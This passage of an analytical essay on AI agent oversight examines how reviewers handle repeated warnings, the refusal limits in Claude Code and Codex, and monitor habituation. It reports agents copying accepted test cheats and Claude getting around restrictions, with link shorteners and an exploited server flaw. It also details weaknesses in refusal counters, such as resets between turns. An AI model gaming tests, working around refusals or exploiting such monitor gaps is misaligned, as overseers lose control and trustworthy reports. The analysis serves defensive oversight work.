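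Permission can't be the whole explanation, because many agents also copied cheats that had been rejected. When an AI reviewer replaced the automatic check, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that the record also taught the agents a method that worked. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. With a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied an accepted one.

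These results may not apply to every agent. About four fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. In simulated networks of 256 agents, the cheating didn't spread to a second problem, where every agent followed the rules. But when agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

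Still, for agents like these, an overseer that becomes less suspicious after an acceptance is adjusting in the wrong direction. The acceptance is almost no evidence that the behaviour is harmless, and it may make the behaviour more common. Withdrawing a mistaken approval may not be enough. It would be sensible to also remove the approved example from any record that other agents read and restart the agents that have seen it, although Vaid didn't test whether removal works.

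### Putting limits on a dismissal

The simplest safeguard is an expiry date. In chemical plants and refineries, the alarm standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 let operators "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which silences it for a limited time before the system has to restore it. Unlike Metrorail's automatic deletion, shelving requires a person to decide to silence a particular alarm, and that decision lapses unless somebody renews it.

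How much expiry helps depends on how good the next review is. Suppose a reviewer has wrongly dismissed a recurring warning about a harmful agent, and each dismissal lasts 30 days. If each new review has a 13.6% chance of catching the harm, the same as the testers' rate, catching it will take about 220 days on average. With a careful reviewer who has an 89% chance, it will take about 34 days. A reviewer who always clicks "renew" will never catch it. Daily expiry would shorten the delay but require 365 reviews a year for each recurring warning, which would probably make careful reviewers careless.

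A dismissal can lapse when the activity changes, provided the reviewer recorded a reason specific enough to test, such as "nightly backup to this server, owned by the database team, under two gigabytes". The overseer can then silence warnings that fit the description and raise any that involve another server, a larger upload or a different time of day. A reason like "false positive" or "approved before" gives the overseer nothing to compare a new warning with. Even a specific reason wouldn't stop a thief whose uploads fit the description, so somebody has to confirm with the database team that the backup is real.

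Recording reasons doesn't make them good. Thiokol gave 17 written reasons when it asked to close a problem. NASA's usual practice was to close a problem only after somebody had corrected it and verified the correction, so checking the request against that rule would have been enough to reject it. After the Challenger accident, NASA improved its records and began to track all anomalies over time, but it later lost Columbia. Vaughan attributes that loss partly to safety offices that still got their funding from the programmes they were meant to oversee.

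Randomly re-examining closed repeats, suggested earlier to keep the estimates of r1 and r0 accurate, is the most promising safeguard because it also makes persistence risky again. If a team investigates 5% of closed repeats, an agent whose warning repeats 40 times has an 87% chance of having at least one investigated. If each investigation catches 89% of harm, the chance of catching the agent is about 84%. In the worked example, which has roughly 4,000 false warnings per million actions, this would add about 200 investigations per million actions if reviewers close all the false warnings.

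The second reviewer should be a different person from the first and shouldn't see the first verdict, since it might sway them. The sample also shows how often reviewers approve harmful actions, which the team needs to know to work out how much weight to give their approvals. When an investigation finds a bad dismissal, the team should reopen every later warning that someone closed because of it.

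Sampling does little against an agent that needs to succeed only once. A harmful action that gets through has a 5% chance of being reviewed later, and by then the data may already be gone. The overseer should therefore require new consent for every irreversible action, however many similar actions people have approved.

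## How coding-agent reviewers count refusals

If an overseer requires new consent and refuses an agent that lacks it, the agent may try again. Claude Code and Codex both count refusals and step in when there are too many. The count is weaker evidence about an agent if overseers often refuse harmless agents several times for the same reason.

### The limits in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code's auto mode pauses after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and the user must then answer a permission prompt. Users can't change these limits. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. According to Anthropic's documentation from September 2026, any allowed action resets the count of consecutive refusals. The session total resets only when it reaches 20, so a pause after three refusals in a row leaves it unchanged.

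In March, Anthropic reported that Claude Code ended an unattended run that reached a limit on refusals. According to Anthropic's documentation from late November, the refused action still doesn't run, but the agent now keeps working. The overseer would have refused that action anyway, so reaching the limit makes no difference unless the team has set up another way to answer prompts.

This weakens protection because every new attempt gives the overseer another chance to miss something. With a miss rate of 17% and independent misses, at least one of three harmful attempts gets through 43% of the time, and at least one of ten gets through 84% of the time. The true figures are probably lower when the agent repeats the same command, because the overseer will tend to give the same answer. Still, a limit that ends the run also limits the number of attempts. A team can build its own limit with a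 hook, a small program that Claude Code runs after each refusal. The hook receives the exact command, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*.

In November, Anthropic also added a setting for attended sessions that denies any action that would otherwise wait for a permission prompt and lets the turn continue. Turning it on presumably also disables the hand-over to a person.

Codex shows a warning and abandons the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. A turn is the work an agent does in response to one message, and Codex counts refusals separately for each turn. Anything other than a refusal resets the count of consecutive refusals. OpenAI documented these limits in May 2026. They may have changed since then, because Anthropic mentioned in August that OpenAI had just released a new version of the reviewer.

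Codex and Claude Code both leave some failed checks out of their refusal counts. Codex reports timeouts separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action is unsafe. Claude Code doesn't count a refusal if a separate safety check stopped the overseer from reviewing the action. When Anthropic's servers do the review but return no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action, and it can stop the turn after ten such responses in a row. It makes sense to separate these cases because an outage is about equally likely whether or not the agent is harmful. An outage can still be a good reason to stop, since nothing is checking the agent.

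### Stopping at the first flag

OpenAI's misalignment monitoring for customers works after the fact, and a single flag can stop a conversation. OpenAI provides no general way to resume a stopped conversation. It tells developers to have someone compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do, rather than retry the work automatically. It also cautions that a flag doesn't prove the agent acted against its instructions.

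The automatic stop works only when OpenAI can recognise later requests as part of the same conversation, which depends on how the developer's software sends them. For other requests through the same interface, OpenAI can send an alert but doesn't stop anything. An older interface, Chat Completions, isn't covered at all. The agent may still be running even after an alert reports a successful block.

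A limit of one suits this kind of monitor, which checks actions after they run, better than it would suit Claude Code's overseer, which checks them beforehand. The overseer's first two refusals prevent harm even though the count hasn't reached three. An action the monitor flags may already be complete, so a limit of three could mean accepting three harmful actions.

Anthropic uses an equally strict rule in its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks whether models aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gain internet access. A single flag blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm interrupts one test, whereas a missed escape could affect systems outside the company.

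False alarms would be a much bigger problem in everyday coding. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, stopping at the first refusal would interrupt 33% of harmless sessions with 100 reviewed actions. To keep that below 1%, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000. Anthropic said it lets the agent continue after a refusal because stopping every time would make long tasks impractical.

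### What an agent does after a refusal

A refusal tells the agent that something is wrong, whereas a detector that only watches can raise the same warning 40 times without the agent finding out. When the reviewer refuses an action, Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reasons and tells it not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround or indirect execution. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise has to stop and ask the user. Because the agent's next step is a response to these instructions, it can be much better evidence than a second warning from a detector.

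The table shows how this could work for an agent at 2% suspicion. The percentages are invented, and each column adds up to 100%.

| Next step after a refusal | Harmful agents | Harmless agents | Factor on the odds of harm | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries the same action again, unchanged | 20% | 15% | 1.3 | 2.6% |
| Seeks the same outcome another way | 50% | 5% | 10 | 17% |
| Chooses a safer alternative | 20% | 55% | 0.36 | 0.7% |
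| Stops and asks the user | 10% | 25% | 0.4 | 0.8% |

An unchanged retry is weak evidence in this example because a harmless agent may assume the refusal was a glitch. A workaround is much more worrying because the agent has understood that one method is blocked and has looked for another. If the overseer refuses both, a plain count of refusals treats them the same, adding one for each. If the overseer mistakenly approves the workaround, the count of consecutive refusals resets to zero, even though suspicion should be rising.

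The overseer has to compare what two actions would achieve to tell a workaround from a safer alternative. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Text-matching software would have treated the two commands as unrelated, but both would have shared the report. The overseer blocked the second command.

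Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of the refusals inside OpenAI. They illustrate this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no review. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. The agent continues by a safer route after four refusals, and stops and asks the user after the other three.

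This supports giving an agent another chance after a refusal, but it is weak evidence about harmful agents, because most of the refused agents may have been harmless. It also isn't clear who decided which solutions were acceptable. If the test was whether the reviewer approved the next attempt, the successes include any workaround the reviewer failed to recognise. In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer missed about 10% of synthetic overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the agent is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle, and they stop runs after repeated refusals partly to make agents less likely to try to game the reviewer.

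Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incident involving Claude. Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. In most of the incidents, Claude couldn't finish a task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

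These incidents don't show how often agents defy an overseer, because Anthropic selected them for cases where something had gone wrong. The obstacles were also mostly technical limits, and meeting a paywall is different from being explicitly told to stop. Anthropic thinks clearer task instructions might have prevented some of the incidents.

A workaround may not come from a malicious goal, since an agent determined to finish its task can behave the same way. The motive makes little difference to the overseer, because taking restricted data is harmful in either case, but it matters more for what happens afterwards. Clearer instructions may be enough for an overeager agent, while an agent following an attacker's instructions should stop work until somebody has found where those instructions came from.

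### How often a harmless agent reaches the limit

As the earlier calculation showed, a harmless agent would draw three independent false refusals in a row only about 6.4 times in 100 million tries. But suppose the agent retries a harmless action after each refusal, and the overseer refuses each retry 90% of the time. The probability that a new action leads to three refusals is then

0.004 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.00324

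or about 1 in 309, which is some 50,000 times as likely. A company whose agents attempt 100,000 new reviewed actions a week would have about 324 false stops a week. With independent errors, it would have one every few years.

The result depends mostly on the chance that one false refusal leads to another, because the formula squares it. If it is 50%, about 1 new action in 1,000 would cause a false stop, and if it is 20%, about 1 in 6,250. The 90% figure is probably too pessimistic for Codex, since its agents usually find an alternative or ask the user. It may be realistic for a task that requires access to a server the overseer doesn't trust.

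Claude Code's rules on consent may also make repeated refusals more likely. Telling the agent "you can force-push" doesn't lift the block on overwriting shared code, because the user also has to name the branch. An approval normally covers one action, so the overseer blocks the next one unless the user has made the permission permanent. These rules are good safeguards against extending consent too far, but a user who gives vague permission may see several refusals in a row for work they wanted done.

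Three refusals in a row can also be weak evidence of harm. If the overseer refuses 90% of retries whether or not the agent is harmful, r1 equals r0, so the second and third refusals leave suspicion at the 2% justified by the first.

The refusals are more informative in the earlier example with good and bad settings. The overseer there wrongly flags 30% of actions in 1% of settings and 0.1% in the rest, so a harmless agent in a randomly chosen setting has about a 1 in 3,700 chance of three refusals in a row. If the overseer refuses a harmful agent's actions 83% of the time, then after three refusals in a row the probability that the agent is harmful is about 17%. That is high enough to ask a person to look, but if Claude Code ended the run every time this happened, about five in six of the agents it stopped would be harmless.

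The limit of 20 refusals per session seems generous. At a false-refusal rate of 0.4%, a session would need an average of 5,000 reviewed actions to accumulate 20 false refusals, and few sessions are likely to be that long. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of Claude Code sessions contained a refusal. If independent false alarms at the 0.4% rate had caused all of those refusals, a typical session would have had only about 26 reviewed actions.

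Refusals accumulate much faster when they have a lasting cause. In a setting where the overseer refuses 30% of harmless actions, an agent reaches 20 refusals after about 67 reviewed actions on average. It usually reaches three in a row sooner, after about 51. So 20 refusals in a short session almost certainly mean either the agent or the overseer has a persistent problem, but the number alone can't show which.

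Claude Code allows for both possibilities. It asks the user to take over, in case the agent is at fault. If auto mode has blocked several actions and the user hasn't described the company's trusted systems, it also offers to draft a description, in case the overseer is missing information. The draft is based partly on the servers and storage locations in commands that Claude ran recently in the same project. This helps if the company forgot to list its own servers. But the user has to accept or discard the draft as a whole, and a destination doesn't become trustworthy just because an agent has used it. As with a drifting baseline, someone should check who owns each new server or storage location before the overseer treats it as normal.

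### Streaks, windows and totals

The limits in Claude Code and Codex count refusals in three ways. A streak counts refusals in a row, a window measures how common they have been recently, and a total counts all of them since the count began, regardless of how much the agent has done.

The table gives the chance that an agent reaches each limit within its first 50 reviewed actions. It assumes that the overseer refuses a fixed share of the agent's actions and that refusals are independent.

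| Refusal rate | Three in a row | Ten in the last 50 | Twenty in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.0003% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 4.5% | 0.4% | 0.007% | about 0% |
| 20% | 27% | 56% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 62% | 96% | 8% |
| 83% | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |

The first row represents a harmless agent with an average overseer, and the last row represents a harmful agent that misbehaves in every action. The harmful agent gets three refusals in a row after only four or five actions on average, so the streak rule is the fastest here. The window rule is better at detecting a sustained refusal rate of 20% or 30%, because a few approvals between refusals don't reset its count. But a 30% rate could equally come from a harmless agent in a bad setting, so the window rule also produces more false stops at that rate.

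The 4.5% row represents an agent that misbehaves in 5% of its actions. On average, such an agent takes about 11,000 reviewed actions to be refused three times in a row, but only about 440 to be refused 20 times in total. The limit on total refusals is therefore the useful one for occasional misbehaviour, although it is slow. By the 20th refusal, the agent has attempted about 22 harmful actions, and the overseer has missed about four of them. With the scores suited to this case, Page's cumulative sum needed only about 135 actions.

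A total also leaves out how many actions the overseer has allowed. Twenty refusals in 100 actions are alarming, but 20 in 5,000 are what we would expect from a harmless agent. With the same scores, 20 refusals are evidence of harm if they occur within about 1,170 reviewed actions, and evidence against it if they are spread over more. Claude Code's limit is the same in both cases. For very long sessions, it would be sensible to also record the number of reviewed actions and base the decision on both counts.

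The streak has a different weakness: one allowed action erases every refusal before it. On those scores, two refusals add about 4.9 and an allowed action subtracts only 0.04, so resetting the count after two refusals gives the allowed action more than 100 times the weight it should have. This matters less in systems that also have a window or a total, which is a good reason to combine the rules. A cumulative sum would fix both problems by subtracting a little for each allowed action without erasing the earlier refusals.

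Refusals rarely drop out of Codex's 50-review window before a turn ends. In OpenAI's illustration, only 72 of 1,000 actions needed review, so it would take about 700 actions to reach 50 reviews. Most turns are probably shorter than that, in which case the limit is effectively ten refusals per turn.

The reset between turns matters more, because an agent that receives nine refusals in one turn starts the next with both counts at zero. This is reasonable if the user has read the refusals and given new instructions, since the new message may supply the missing consent. But if the agent finished its turn without reaching a limit, the user may not have noticed the refusals. A short list of the refused actions at the end of the turn would make the reset easier to defend.

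Claude Code keeps a running total of refusals for each session, which a new message doesn't clear, but it doesn't add totals across sessions. If 20 sessions each produce one refusal for an upload to the same unknown server, each session's total is one, and nobody gets a prompt. The cause could be a company server that someone forgot to list, or malicious instructions in a file that all 20 agents have read. Either would be worth investigating. To notice the pattern, a company needs a record of refusals across all its agents that it can search by destination and outcome.

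Refusals from different agents shouldn't automatically be added into one total. If 1,000 agents each carry out 100 reviewed actions a day, a false-positive rate of 0.4% produces about 400 false refusals a day, so a shared limit of 20 would be useless. It would be more informative to compare each destination with its own history and alert someone when several agents that don't normally contact a server all start trying to reach it.

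### Whether model reviewers habituate

These calculations assume that the overseer judges the tenth attempt as carefully as the first. People often don't, and a language model might not either. But a model reviewer doesn't get tired, and its weights don't change during a session, so if it becomes more lenient, the cause has to be something in the text it reads.

In the standard setup, Claude Code's overseer sees the agent's commands but not their results, and each refusal comes back to the agent as a result. So the overseer can probably see that an agent has tried the same upload three times, but not that the first two attempts were refused. This should keep earlier verdicts from influencing the next one. But the overseer also can't recognise the third attempt as defiance, which makes the separate count of refusals more important.

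Codex's reviewer typically reads command results, so its input may include earlier refusals. It could rightly treat them as a sign of persistence. It could also repeat its previous verdict without reassessing the request, or become more likely to approve a request the more often it is repeated. OpenAI's published detection rates combine many cases and don't show which of these happens.

The best direct evidence against habituation is the flat blocking rate of Claude Code's overseer in the experiment with paid testers. But each session contained only one dangerous command, so the experiment tested the effect of many ordinary requests, not of repeated refusals.

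In Anthropic's tests, an overseer did worse on a set of real overeager actions when it also read the agent's messages and the results of its commands. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's account of events to influence the verdict. The longer transcript differed in both length and content, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The set also contained only 52 actions.

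The order of the text may also matter. Kawada and Kellis found that the order in which language models received evidence affected their conclusions. If that also applies to overseers, an overseer might judge the same action differently if a refusal came before ten approvals instead of after them. The size of any such effect is unknown. Claude Code's overseer sometimes mistakes an earlier approval for consent to a new action. This resembles habituation, although it could happen after a single approval.

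Long sessions can also make an overseer more lenient by removing information. If a user writes "don't push" at the start, Claude Code's overseer looks for that instruction in the transcript at every check. When the conversation gets too long, Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary, which may omit the instruction. The overseer could then allow a push that it would have blocked earlier. This can look like habituation, but the remedy is to store the instruction as a permanent rule, which Anthropic recommends for anything that has to hold.

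Long sessions can also increase refusals. In September, Anthropic's documentation described network requests that Claude Code denied because the conversation had become too long for the overseer to read. Such refusals would become more common late in a session, but they would not be evidence that the agent had become more dangerous. A team that studies refusals over time should exclude them first, or it may mistake them for increased suspicion.

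A direct test of habituation would place the same dangerous action after zero, five and 20 refusals, then repeat this with approvals. Reliably detecting a fall in the blocking rate from 89% to 80% would require about 250 separate cases in each condition. To separate the effect of repetition from that of length, some transcripts should contain the same amount of harmless text but no earlier verdicts.
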